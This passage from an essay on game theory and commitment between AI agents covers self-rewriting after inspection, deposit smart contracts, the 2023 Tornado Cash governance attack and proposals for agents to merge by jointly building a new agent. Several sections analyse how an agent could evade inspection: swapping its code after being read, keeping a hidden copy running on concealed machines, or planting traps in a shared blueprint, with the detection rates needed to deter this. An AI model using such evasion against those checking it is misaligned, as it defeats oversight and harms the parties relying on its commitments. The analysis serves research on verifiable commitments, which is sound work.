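At $t = 0$ the signal reveals nothing, and at $t = 1$ it identifies the opponent. A transparency of 0.48 means that the signal removes about 1.44 of the 3 bits of uncertainty. Such a signal would name the right program about 74% of the time, not 48%, if its errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong programs.

They varied transparency in steps of 0.01. With a caution of 0.8 and lists based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it when programs with higher payoffs spread. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

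| Caution | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below these levels, populations generally ended in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, with lists based on behaviour, the mix of programs instead kept cycling and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%. Whether there is a single threshold also depends on the open question about short proofs. If those proofs exist, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear in between.

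The change is sharp partly because a given opponent always produces the same list, and a program switches from defection to cooperation as soon as a total crosses its caution level. The payoffs and the set of equilibria can therefore change only in jumps as transparency rises. Readings with random errors might produce a more gradual change.

The programs also receive more information than the single draw from the list that the transparency figure describes. Each program gets the whole list, and its actual opponent always has the highest probability on it unless transparency is zero. A program that picked the most probable entry would therefore identify its opponent every time, even at a transparency of 0.01. The thresholds show how much transparency these particular cautious rules need, not the minimum for cooperation in general.

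The equilibria also hold only against switches to one of the other seven programs. None of them was written to resemble DupocBot on the list and then defect against it, so the simulations leave out the pretender Binmore had in mind.

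## An agent that rewrites itself after being read

An accurate reading of an agent's code can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose player 1 displays the program it is running, and player 2 reads it correctly and commits to cooperating. If player 1 then installs a program that defects, player 2 gets −1.

### The order of events

Without Tennenholtz's shared computer, an exchange of code takes place in steps.

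1. Player 1 displays its program.
2. Player 2 inspects it.
3. Player 2 commits to an action, or to a program that will choose one.
4. Player 1 may rewrite its program.
5. Both players act.

If player 1 rewrites its program between steps 2 and 3, player 2 can read it again. After step 3, player 2 can no longer respond to a rewrite.

The program game combines these steps into one, because each program reads the others while it is choosing. The essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* orders moves by what each player knows when it chooses, not by clock time. Two programs that read each other at runtime form a loop, since each move can depend on the other. If player 1 rewrites itself after being read, the loop breaks, because player 2's commitment depends on code that player 1 has discarded. Player 1's move can still depend on that commitment.

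In ordinary software, programmers call this gap a "time of check to time of use" fault. A system checks a file, someone swaps it, and the system then uses the new one.

Changing the order of play only changes which player has to trust the other's code. If player 1 acts first and player 2 sees the result, player 2 no longer has to trust player 1's code, but player 1 has to trust player 2's.

### Rewrites inside and outside the code

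Some programs contain instructions to rewrite themselves. A program might cooperate for its first thousand steps and then overwrite its rule with "defect". It is still a single program, and $\mathrm{run}(p \,\|\, q)$ is its final output after all its changes to itself. DupocBot has to prove that this final output is cooperation before it cooperates, so if its proof system is sound, a program cannot exploit it by rewriting itself in this way.

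A complete reading of a program could in principle reveal that it will rewrite itself, though by Rice's theorem no method catches every internal rewrite in every program. A program may also download its next version from the internet, in which case the reader can see the download instruction but not the new code. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the program cooperates whatever file arrives.

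An external rewrite comes from outside the displayed program. The owner or another process on the same machine copies a different file over the old one, or a part of the system that the reader never saw takes over the decision. The displayed program contains no sign of this. DupocBot's proof is then about a program that no longer makes the choice, however large its proof budget. If player 2 has no other way to notice the replacement, it is an undetectable deviation, and the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues leaves only mutual defection. Even a full log of the displayed program's activity would show only that this program ran, not whether anything else did.

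Whether an update counts as an external rewrite depends on how much code the reader receives. Suppose an update service installs any file that arrives with the right password. To a reader who has only the agent's own code, an update is an external rewrite. A reader who also has the update service's code can see that the agent's behaviour depends on whoever holds the password. The code doesn't show what that person intends, but it helps a good deal to know that such a person exists.

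A line in the program that forbids changes adds no protection, because anyone who can edit the program can delete the line. Judge Benjamin Cardozo made the same point about contracts in a 1919 New York case, *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*, writing that a clause that forbids a change "may be changed like any other". Something outside the text has to enforce the prohibition.

### How likely detection must be

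Suppose player 2 keeps watching after it has read the code. It notices a rewrite with probability $d$ in time to withdraw its cooperation, and if it notices, it defects. Player 1 gets 2 if it keeps its code. If it switches to a program that defects, it gets 0 when player 2 notices and 3 when player 2 doesn't, for an average of $3(1-d)$. Keeping the code pays if

$$2 \ge 3(1-d), \quad \text{that is, if } d \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

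If the probability $d$ of detecting a rewrite is only 0.2, rewriting is worth 2.4 to player 1, but player 1 is unlikely to get it. A player 2 that knows $d$ expects the rewrite and refuses to cooperate, so both get 0. Player 1 would be better off if its rewrites were easier to detect.

False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter rewriting. Suppose player 2 wrongly concludes with probability $f$ that player 1 has rewritten its code, and so defects against a program that is still cooperating. Keeping the code then gives player 1 an expected payoff of $2(1-f) - f = 2 - 3f$, and the condition becomes $d - f \ge 1/3$. If player 2 raises the alarm at random half the time, $d = f = 0.5$, so the condition fails and player 1 does better by rewriting its code.

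Timing affects $d$ as much as reading accuracy does. If player 2 rereads the code once, at a random moment in the last hour, and player 1 swaps its code at the start of the last minute, $d$ is 1/60 even if player 2 reads perfectly. If player 1 knows when the check will happen, it can swap after the check, and $d$ is 0.

If rewriting costs player 1 an amount $k$, whether or not player 2 notices, the threshold falls to

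$$d \ge \frac{1-k}{3}.$$

With $k = 0.4$, a detection probability of 0.2 is enough. Once $k$ reaches 1, it cancels the whole gain from defecting, and player 2 does not need to watch. $k$ may well be that high if the agent has to build and test a replacement for a large system, but it is almost zero if the agent only has to copy a prepared file over an old one.

If player 2 notices the rewrite in time, it may also refuse later deals worth $L$ to player 1. With this added loss, player 1 does at least as well by keeping its code if $d \ge 1/(3+L)$. If the lost deals amount to one further game of mutual cooperation, $L = 2$ and the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

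Even if player 2 learns of the rewrite only from the result, the loss of future games can be enough to deter player 1 from rewriting its code. Suppose the players meet again after each game with probability $w$, and player 2 never cooperates again after a defection. Player 1 can then expect $w/(1-w)$ further games, each worth 2, and it gains only 1 by defecting now. Player 1 therefore does at least as well by keeping its code if $2w/(1-w) \ge 1$, that is, if $w$ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as before. This is how cooperation ordinarily works in repeated games, and it fails if player 1 can come back under a new name.

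### Costs that rise towards a deadline

Plans often become harder to change as the time to act approaches. Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* models two players who announce actions and can change them as often as they like before a deadline. The penalty for each change rises over time, and close to the deadline it exceeds anything a player could gain by changing.

In their example, a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and the established firm decides whether to fight. Making a change at time $t$ lowers a firm's payoff by $t$, and the deadline is time 20. Payoff pairs list the established firm's payoff first.

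| | Newcomer enters | Newcomer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Don't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

If both firms chose only once, the newcomer would enter, because the established firm does better by not fighting whatever the newcomer does. In Caruana and Einav's game, the newcomer stays out. If the newcomer were still planning to enter just before time 5, the established firm could pay slightly less than 5 to announce a fight. The newcomer would then pay about 5 to withdraw rather than lose 10, and the established firm would end up with slightly more than the 5 it gets from sharing the market. The newcomer foresees this and never enters, so the established firm never has to announce the fight. The threat is credible here because the firms can change their plans late.

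The same rules give a bad result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player gains 1 by switching from cooperation to defection, so the last player who can switch for less than 1 does so. The other player foresees this and defects earlier, so both announce defection from the start. A rising cost of rewriting therefore cannot sustain cooperation if it is still below 1 after the players have read each other, unless something else deters the switch.

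Mutual monitoring can sometimes sustain cooperation even when players can change their actions. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) studies players who prepare actions and then get chances to revise them at random times until a deadline, and it shows when they can sustain cooperation. These players watch each other's behaviour during the revisions, so they can respond to an early defection, whereas an agent can't respond to a rewrite that is hidden from it.

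### Contracts that the parties can change in secret

Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s. The owner of a firm hires a manager to compete with a rival and publishes the manager's contract, which works like a displayed program. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player who gave them. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai show that if everyone knows the contracts, delegates can make any Pareto optimal outcome the game's only equilibrium, in the usual refined sense. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse, as with mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

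However, the owner and the manager can publish one contract and secretly sign another. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asks whether a contract commits anyone if the rival cannot see it. He assumes that the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract would solve the usual problems between them, such as getting the manager to work hard. Under these assumptions, unseen contracts do not change the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. As with undetectable deviations, the commitment therefore has no effect on the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

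Katz thinks that real cases typically break his assumptions. For example, an owner may have to pay a salesperson by commission to make them work at all, and the commission also makes them sell more aggressively. A rival that has never seen the contract can guess that it contains such a clause and that the owner has a reason to keep it. A clause that exists for internal reasons can therefore also commit the firm.

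Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a visible contract that the parties can renegotiate later. An established firm agrees with its workers to produce so much that a newcomer would lose money. If a newcomer enters anyway, the firm and its workers both gain by cutting output and sharing the savings. When the firm and workers have the same information, the newcomer can expect this cut, so the contract deters nobody. When one side has private information, it might ask for a cut on false grounds, and the other may do better to insist on the original terms. The high output can then survive renegotiation, so the contract can keep some of its deterrent effect.

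By contrast, *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which unobserved delegation is still beneficial, even though the players could play the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the delegate receives incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

An ultimatum game in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) helps show why. A proposer makes either a low offer, which leaves $5 for the proposer and $1 for the responder, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts $1, so the proposer makes the low offer. If the responder instead sends a delegate whose pay depends on refusing low offers, and the proposer knows this, the proposer makes the high offer.

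Suppose the proposer sees the delegate's contract with probability $v$, and otherwise assumes the delegate is soft and makes the low offer. Leaving aside the delegate's fee, a tough contract earns the responder $5v$ and a soft one earns 1, so the responder prefers the tough contract if $v$ is above 1/5. A proposer who doesn't see the contract should then also expect a tough delegate and make the high offer. A chance of exposure above 1/5 therefore restores the commitment, much as a detection probability of 1/3 does in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

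Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer may not need to see the contract, provided it sees that the responder has hired a delegate. A responder could accept a low offer in person for free and has no reason to pay a delegate to do it, so the proposer should infer that the delegate is tough. This inference requires a stronger notion of equilibrium than the usual one, because the usual one also allows the proposer to treat any delegate as soft.

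*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an experiment in which responders with unobserved delegates ended up with a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegates were more willing to accept tough offers. An agent may therefore look weaker if it hands its decision to a program nobody can read.

### Who has to agree to the change

Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody renegotiates once the game has begun. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, drop this assumption and ask whether a commitment can survive renegotiation. In their version, the responder plays in person but has a side contract with a neutral third party. Suppose the ultimatum payoffs are as above and, in return for a fee, the third party must pay the responder 1.5 whenever the responder refuses an offer.

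1. After a low offer, refusing earns the responder 1.5 and accepting earns 1, so the responder refuses. The third party loses 1.5.
2. Both would prefer a new deal in which the third party pays 0.75 if the responder accepts. The responder would get 1.75 and the third party would lose only 0.75.
3. If the third party can see the low offer, it agrees. The proposer foresees this and makes the low offer, so the contract has no effect.
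4. If the third party cannot see the offer, it has reason to refuse. A responder with a high offer would accept it anyway and would ask for the 0.75 as a free gift.
5. The original contract then stands, and the proposer makes the high offer.

The commitment survives because the third party can't tell a useful change from an attempt to get money for nothing. Gerratana and Koçkesen also show that this protection fails when the couple who disagree about the opera and the prize fight choose one after the other. Suppose the first to choose prefers the opera and the second prefers the fight. Each values going together at 2 for their preferred event and 1 for the other, and going alone at 0. The second person promises to pay a third party a penalty of 1.5 for going to the opera, hoping that the first will choose the fight.

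If the first person goes to the opera anyway, the second asks the third party to cut the penalty to 0.5. The third party can agree without knowing where the first person went, because nobody would accept even a 0.5 penalty to sit at the opera alone. The second person then goes to the opera, as the first foresaw, and the first gets the outcome they wanted.

Delay can also protect a contract. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics) studies a seller's intermediary who can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate the intermediary's own contract. Because renegotiating takes time, part of the commitment survives.

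An agent that rewrites itself, or an owner who replaces its code, usually needs no one else's agreement and can make the change in a fraction of a second. Secret replacement is therefore easier for software than for the firms in these models. A designer could make it harder by requiring a second key-holder to approve every change, but the opponent would have to know that the requirement is real and that the key-holder would gain nothing by agreeing.

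### What can change in an AI agent

An AI agent built on a language model has several parts that affect its decisions, and different people can change them.

| Part | What it is | How it can change after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set by training | The developer trains the model further or substitutes another |
| Instructions | Text the operator places before each task | The operator edits the text |
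| Memory | Notes kept from earlier tasks | The agent adds to them as it works |
| Tools | Search engines, databases and other services the agent calls | Their owners update them |
| Surrounding program | Code that calls the model and carries out its decisions | The operator installs a new version |

Memory is the hardest part to classify. The code that writes the agent's notes may be fully visible, which makes the rewrite internal, but what the agent writes depends on messages that arrive after the inspector has read the code. The agent can therefore become less cooperative without anyone replacing its code.

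In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok on the social network X without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A reader who had studied only Grok's weights beforehand could not have predicted the change. xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions, which lets outsiders read them but doesn't show that Grok receives the same text at any given moment.

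The surrounding program can also change the decision-maker automatically, as the safety filter did in Glass's tournament.

Operators have good reason to keep the ability to change an agent's code, because they need to correct faults they discover after release. If an operator gives up that ability so that others will believe the agent's commitments, any fault in the code becomes as hard to remove as the commitments.

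## Smart contracts, and the Tornado Cash vote of May 2023

An agent whose owner can secretly replace its code could put its promise on a blockchain, which runs on machines the owner does not control. A blockchain is a record of accounts and balances that many computers keep in identical copies and update by the same rules. A *smart contract* is a program in that record that has its own address and can hold money.

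When someone deploys a contract on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain for such programs, the network's computers store its bytecode, the low-level instructions they will later execute. To use the contract, a person or agent sends a message to its address. The computers then run the bytecode at that address and work out the new balances. If one computer ran different code and got different balances, the others would reject its version. The code at the address is therefore both the displayed program and the running program. (Few people can read bytecode, so authors often publish the source code too, and anyone can compile it and check that the result matches.)

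In Tennenholtz's example, the owner of the disk could ignore the shared computer's output. Nobody can ignore a smart contract's output in this way, because only the contract's bytecode can move the money it holds.

### A deposit that makes defection unprofitable

Before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents could each pay a deposit $D$ into a contract with these rules.

1. If only one deposit arrives by the deadline, the contract returns it and has no further effect.
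2. If both arrive, the agents play.
3. An agent that cooperates gets its deposit back.
4. An agent that defects forfeits its deposit to the other agent.

With the payoffs used earlier, defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other does. Under the contract it also costs the agent $D$, so defection is unprofitable if $D > 1$. With a deposit of 1.5, the payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
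|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 in both columns. The threshold is the same if the contract destroys forfeited deposits, but a cooperator who meets a defector then gets −1 instead of 0.5. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models with similar contracts. In one of its examples, a player who chooses a certain action loses 6 points, which are split equally among the other players. The contract takes effect only if every player accepts it.

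When deviations can't be detected, only the Nash equilibria of the underlying game remain possible. The deposit changes that game so that mutual cooperation is its Nash equilibrium. Agents can therefore cooperate even if they hide all their code, provided that the contract receives information about what they did.

That is easy if cooperating means making a payment on the same blockchain. If it means delivering goods or keeping a secret, someone has to report the outcome to the contract. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says smart contracts can't be used without a reliable digital connection to such facts. The agents can't report the outcome themselves, because each would gain $D$ by accusing the other.

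Suppose a neutral reporter catches a defector with probability $d$ and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability $f$. An agent then loses $dD$ on average by defecting and $fD$ by cooperating, so the deposit deters defection if

$$(d - f)\,D > 1.$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, the deposit must exceed 2.5. If the reporter accuses cooperators as often as defectors, no deposit is large enough.

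A contract can also make the agents' moves for them. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025), each player deploys a contract with a rule for how much the player will invest given any amount the others invest, and locks up enough money to cover it. A coordinating contract then searches for investments that satisfy every player's rule, carries them out and returns the leftover money.

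In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has only four rules to choose from: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player or do the opposite. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both players choose to match. Two matching rules also allow mutual defection, but Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a pair of rules by whichever allowed outcome they prefer. A player who switches to always defecting makes mutual defection the only possible outcome and so ends up worse off. These rules respond to actions instead of programs, so nobody has to predict what unfamiliar code will do.

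Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that nobody can change a contract after deployment. In May 2023, Tornado Cash voters who relied on that assumption lost control of the organisation they ran.

### What the Tornado Cash voters approved

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes users' money to obscure where it came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 over alleged money laundering. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) governs it. People get voting power by locking up a token called TORN, and smart contracts carry out the changes they approve. Each proposal is itself a smart contract. If voters approve it, the governance system runs the code at the proposal's address with the system's own powers.

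The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2023) and Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, published technical accounts of the attack. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, included it in a study of 28 incidents.

1. The attacker submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the voters had accepted before. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Tornado Cash DAO suffers hostile takeover*, its stated purpose was to penalise participants who had cheated.
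2. Voters could inspect both the description and the code. The code contained one extra function, which allowed the contract to delete itself. Many voters overlooked it, and the proposal passed on 20 May.
3. The attacker deleted the approved code and put different code at the same address.
4. The governance system ran the new code, which gave 10,000 votes to each of many accounts that the attacker controlled, 1.2 million in all.

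Step 3 was possible because Ethereum computes a contract's address from details of how it was created, and two different programs could end up with the same address. The attacker had created the proposal through another contract that allowed this. Once the first program was gone, the second could take its place.

The attacker now had a large majority, since there were only about 700,000 legitimate votes. Behnke gives about 70,000, but this is probably a mistake, because the attacker later drained 483,000 TORN from the vault that held the locked votes.

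The voters read the program accurately, but their approval applied to its address rather than to the code they had read. The attacker rewrote the program after the vote but before the system acted on it, when the voters could no longer respond.

The voters could still have seen the danger, because the function that allowed the swap was in the code they approved. They could not have read the replacement, which was not yet at the address. *Be Careful What You Vote For* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) recounts that the security researcher known as samczsun advised voters who rely on a contract's source code staying the same to check that the contract can't delete itself.

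The governance system could also have protected them by storing a cryptographic hash of the approved code, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the code does, and refusing to run code with a different hash. If the approved code relied on a second contract that someone could change, the system would have to check that contract too.

### How the attack ended

Control of the governance system allowed the attacker to take the tokens held in it and disable a central part of the service. But The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reported that the attacker could not take the money users had deposited for mixing, except in one upgradeable pool on another blockchain. The code of the other pools gave voters no power over deposits, so the attacker could not use a stolen majority to take them.

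Estimates of the theft differ mainly because the price of TORN fell sharply during the attack. Behnke's figure of $2,173,500 values all 483,000 tokens at $4.50 each. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reported that the attacker had swapped most of the tokens for $890,000 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and still held tokens worth $160,000.

The attacker then proposed to undo the takeover. The proposal passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none and was due to take effect a day later. OpenZeppelin suggests that the attacker may have cared more about selling the tokens than about keeping control. Fortune (2023) reported that by then the attacker had laundered 572 ether through Tornado Cash itself. Ronghui Gu, co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune that DAOs needed independent audits of their proposals but did not routinely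 get them, because audits are expensive and slow down voting.

Swapping code after a vote seems to be rare. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) examined the contracts that DAO proposals call and found none whose code could be swapped in the same way. More often the code stays the same and the description is false. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied 69 malicious proposals. One, at Fei DAO, was described as a routine exchange of assets but would have given the attacker administrative control. Voters could have discovered this by simulating the proposal, as *Mind the Gap* did. Simulating the Tornado Cash proposal before the vote would not have exposed the attack, because the harmless code was still in place.

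### Contracts that their owners can upgrade

Ethereum has since closed the route that the attacker used. Under *EIP-6780*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal that took effect in March 2024, a contract that self-destructs sends its money away but keeps its code, unless it self-destructs in the same transaction that created it. The proposal's stated reason was a planned change in how Ethereum stores data. Buterin (2024) explains in *Next steps in the Purge* that a contract with code at the start of a transaction or block is now guaranteed to have the same code at the end.

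Even so, a contract's behaviour can change while its code stays the same. A *proxy* is a contract that passes each message to a second contract, whose address it looks up in its own storage. If the proxy allows its owner to change that address, the owner can replace the code that handles the messages without changing the proxy's bytecode.

*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi and Adams, 2025) found that 14.2% of the contracts on Ethereum in September 2022 were proxies, though one common type is meant for making cheap copies of a contract. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counted 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and BSC, another blockchain. Their owners had upgraded only about 10% of them, but had upgraded a few nearly a hundred times.

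Owners want this power so they can repair faults, as the operators of AI agents do. An upgradeable contract can still support a commitment if the reader knows who can change it and how quickly. If the code delays any upgrade by seven days, and the two agents will settle their deal within two days, the reader can treat the program as fixed during the deal.

The people who run the network's computers can also override a contract if enough of them agree. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a bug in an investment fund called The DAO and took ether worth about $50 million. The fund's code could not be changed, but most of the Ethereum community adopted a changed version of the record that returned the money. The unchanged version continues as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. The community is unlikely to do this for an ordinary deposit.

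### AI agents that sign contracts

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI agents hire each other through smart contracts, on the grounds that nobody can sue an agent. The client locks up the payment, the worker submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the computation, and the contract checks the proof and pays.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write such agreements themselves. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each starts with chips of mostly one colour, so they often need each other's help. In one version, they can promise to supply the chips for each other's later moves, but either can break its promise after receiving help.

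With a contract, the players first negotiate which squares each will provide chips for. Another model turns the result into a structured list, and both players must accept it. The game's software then transfers the chips, and a player who doesn't have enough scores zero. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the models had negotiated could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. But the software controlled every chip and move, so a player could not act outside the game.

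On a real blockchain, an agent can act outside the contract. Suppose an agent pays a deposit and promises not to sell a dataset to anyone else, but would gain 1 from a second sale. The contract can't stop the agent from making that sale from another account. It can only take the deposit if someone traces the account back to the agent. If the chance of that is 1 in 50, and there are no false accusations, the deposit must exceed 50 to deter the sale.

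Registering agents on a blockchain doesn't solve this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations. The blockchain holds only links and hashes. The files that describe an agent are stored elsewhere, and the owner can change the link. Of more than 170,000 registered agents, only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with at least one live service. Faking or destroying a reputation cost a median of less than six cents. The part of the standard meant to record independent checks of agents' work was not yet in use.

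*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent with a bad reputation can also return under a new identity. A deposit works better here because an agent that forfeits it has lost the money whatever name it uses next. But deposits can back threats as well as promises. An agent could deposit money that it loses if it fails to carry out a threat, which gives its victim more reason to give in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists extortion among the dangers of credible commitments between AI systems.

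Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, try to extend enforcement beyond the blockchain. They place the agent in a sandbox called the Airlock, where it can affect the outside world only through approved tools. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof.

In their example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The contract allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and this one has no rating yet, so the agent can't produce a valid proof and the booking doesn't go through. When the agent requests a rating, the hotel gets a 5, and a second request returns the same result. The family that hired the agent doesn't need to know why the agent preferred that hotel.

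The parties have to trust the Airlock's software and its description of what the tools do. Ciliberto and colleagues rely on hardware reports to show which software is running. The guarantee covers only what the agent does from inside the Airlock. The agency could run a second copy of the agent on its own machine, with other accounts and no Airlock, and the contract would not bind that copy.

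## Two agents that build a third together

A contract binds only the money and machines under its control, so an agent that signs one can still act using other resources. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about cooperation between AI systems on LessWrong, has suggested that two agents could instead agree on a decision procedure, build a new agent that follows it, give the new agent everything they own, and shut down.

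### Replacing an agent instead of reading it

In *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dai (2009) discusses the rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, would use with an AI that wants only paperclips: cooperate if he expects it to cooperate exactly when he does. Dai objects that the AI would want Yudkowsky to believe this while it defects, so Yudkowsky would have to spend resources on checking.

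Dai had earlier asked on the SL4 mailing list how superintelligent AIs could prove their source code to each other. Tim Freeman replied with a procedure for an agent $A$ that wants to convince an agent $B$.

1. $A$ and $B$ jointly monitor a manufacturing process.
2. The process builds a new agent, $A'$, and both observe that it runs source code $S$.
3. $A$ gives all its resources to $A'$ and shuts down.

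Freeman's procedure never establishes what code $A$ was running. $A$ could be an unreadable neural network, or it could have lied about its code for years. If $A'$ now controls everything that $A$ controlled, only the code of $A'$ matters, and $B$ watched that code being installed.

Dai's version adds one step, in which $B$ also gives its resources to $A'$ and shuts down. He calls the underlying technique "secure joint construction". The monitored replacement is Freeman's idea, which Dai applied to merging. Dai therefore thinks that proving one's source code and merging need the same technology. To prove their code, two strangers must each rebuild themselves while the other watches, and a factory that can do that can also build one agent for both.

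In *trade or merge?*, a message to the same list, Dai (2008) also compares trading with merging as ways for two companies to cooperate. If they trade, they pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to ensure that managers and staff serve the owners. He suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs.

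### Why neither agent gains by backing out

A merger can enforce an agreement, for example in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a construction service accepts a program from each player and builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player then decides whether to hand its move to the machine built from its program. Both submit this program, $S$: "If both players have handed me their moves, cooperate for both. Otherwise defect."

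1. If both hand over their moves, the machine cooperates twice and each player gets 2.
2. If player 1 keeps its move, the machine controls only player 2's move and defects. Player 1 gets at most 0.
3. If player 1 submits a different program, the service builds a second machine. The machine running $S$ again controls at most player 2's move and defects, so player 1 still gets at most 0.

The new machine does the job of Tennenholtz's shared computer, but the players build it themselves and need no outside referee. With two players, a merger can also support the same range of outcomes as programs that read each other.

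A merger makes random choices easier, because the merged agent can toss a coin for both players. Farrell and Rabin's couple chose between the opera and the fight by each saying "odd" or "even" at random. Two separate programs can do something similar by each including a random number and checking whether the sum is even. But if one player sees the other's number first, it can pick its own number to get the outcome it prefers.

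One agent may have to hand over its resources first. To protect it, Dai proposes programming the new agent with a fallback. If $B$ never hands over its resources, $A'$ acts as $A$ would have acted alone, and if $A$ backs out, $A'$ acts as $B$ would have. The agent that goes first then loses nothing by doing so, provided that the new agent can tell whether the other transfer has happened. The agents could also transfer their resources in a hundred equal instalments, so that neither is ever more than 1% ahead of the other, but some things, such as a legal privilege, can't be divided.

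The agents still have to decide what to agree on. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes AIs merging by combining their utility functions, which measure how much an agent values each outcome. A simple combination can leave one agent with nothing. Suppose the merged agent has 100 units to divide and maximises 0.6 times the first agent's share plus 0.4 times the second's. It gives all 100 to the first agent, whose units carry more weight, so the second agent would not agree to merge. Dai came to prefer cooperative game theory, which studies binding agreements, because the terms must give each agent a reason to join.

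### What an agent may keep back

The construction service assumes that a player has one move and either hands it over or doesn't. A real agent may have bank accounts, passwords and computers that the other side doesn't know about. It could hand over everything visible and leave a copy of itself running on a hidden machine. A promise to shut down adds little, because after a complete transfer the new agent can switch off the old one's computers itself, and after an incomplete one the old agent may still be running somewhere.

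So $B$ now needs to know what $A$ owns instead of what code $A$ runs. That may be easier, since a data centre is harder to hide than code. Defenders of merging also reply that a new agent with nearly all the resources would outcompete whatever its makers had kept. This reply is good where strength depends on size, but poor where a small reserve, such as a single stolen password, could do great damage.

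Both agents must also understand the blueprint. If the new agent is a large neural network, they face the difficulty Marcellino raised of proving anything about such systems. But they can design the new agent to be readable, even though they can't make themselves readable. An agent too complicated for anyone to understand can still send a simple representative to a negotiation, and has a reason to, because the other side won't accept one it can't read.

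Building a third agent together works best when that agent has a narrow job, such as dividing one sum of money. An agent that takes over everything its makers did probably has to be about as complicated as they were. A narrow agent is easier to read, but its makers keep control of everything outside its job and can still use that against each other.

A cleverer agent might also hide a trap in the blueprint. An inspector who is no cleverer than the agent can still deter this by catching enough traps that setting one isn't worthwhile, as airport checkpoints do with smuggling. Suppose an honest merger is worth 2 to an agent, a successful trap is worth $T$, and a discovered trap is worth 0. The calculation is the same as for a hidden rewrite, with $T$ in place of 3, so an agent does at least as well by being honest if the inspector discovers traps with probability at least $1 - 2/T$. With $T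 = 3$, discovering one trap in three is enough. Merging puts far more at risk than an ordinary deal, so it needs far better inspection. If a trap would capture everything the other agent owns and $T$ is 200, the inspector has to discover 99% of traps.

### Watching the factory

Even if both agents understand the blueprint, each has to trust the equipment it uses to watch the construction. A neutral site helps, because neither agent controls it and neither has to let the other into its own systems, where the visitor might steal secrets. Each can bring its own instruments instead of relying on the other's. But those instruments may contain parts that someone has tampered with, or may be too crude to detect a small change to a chip.

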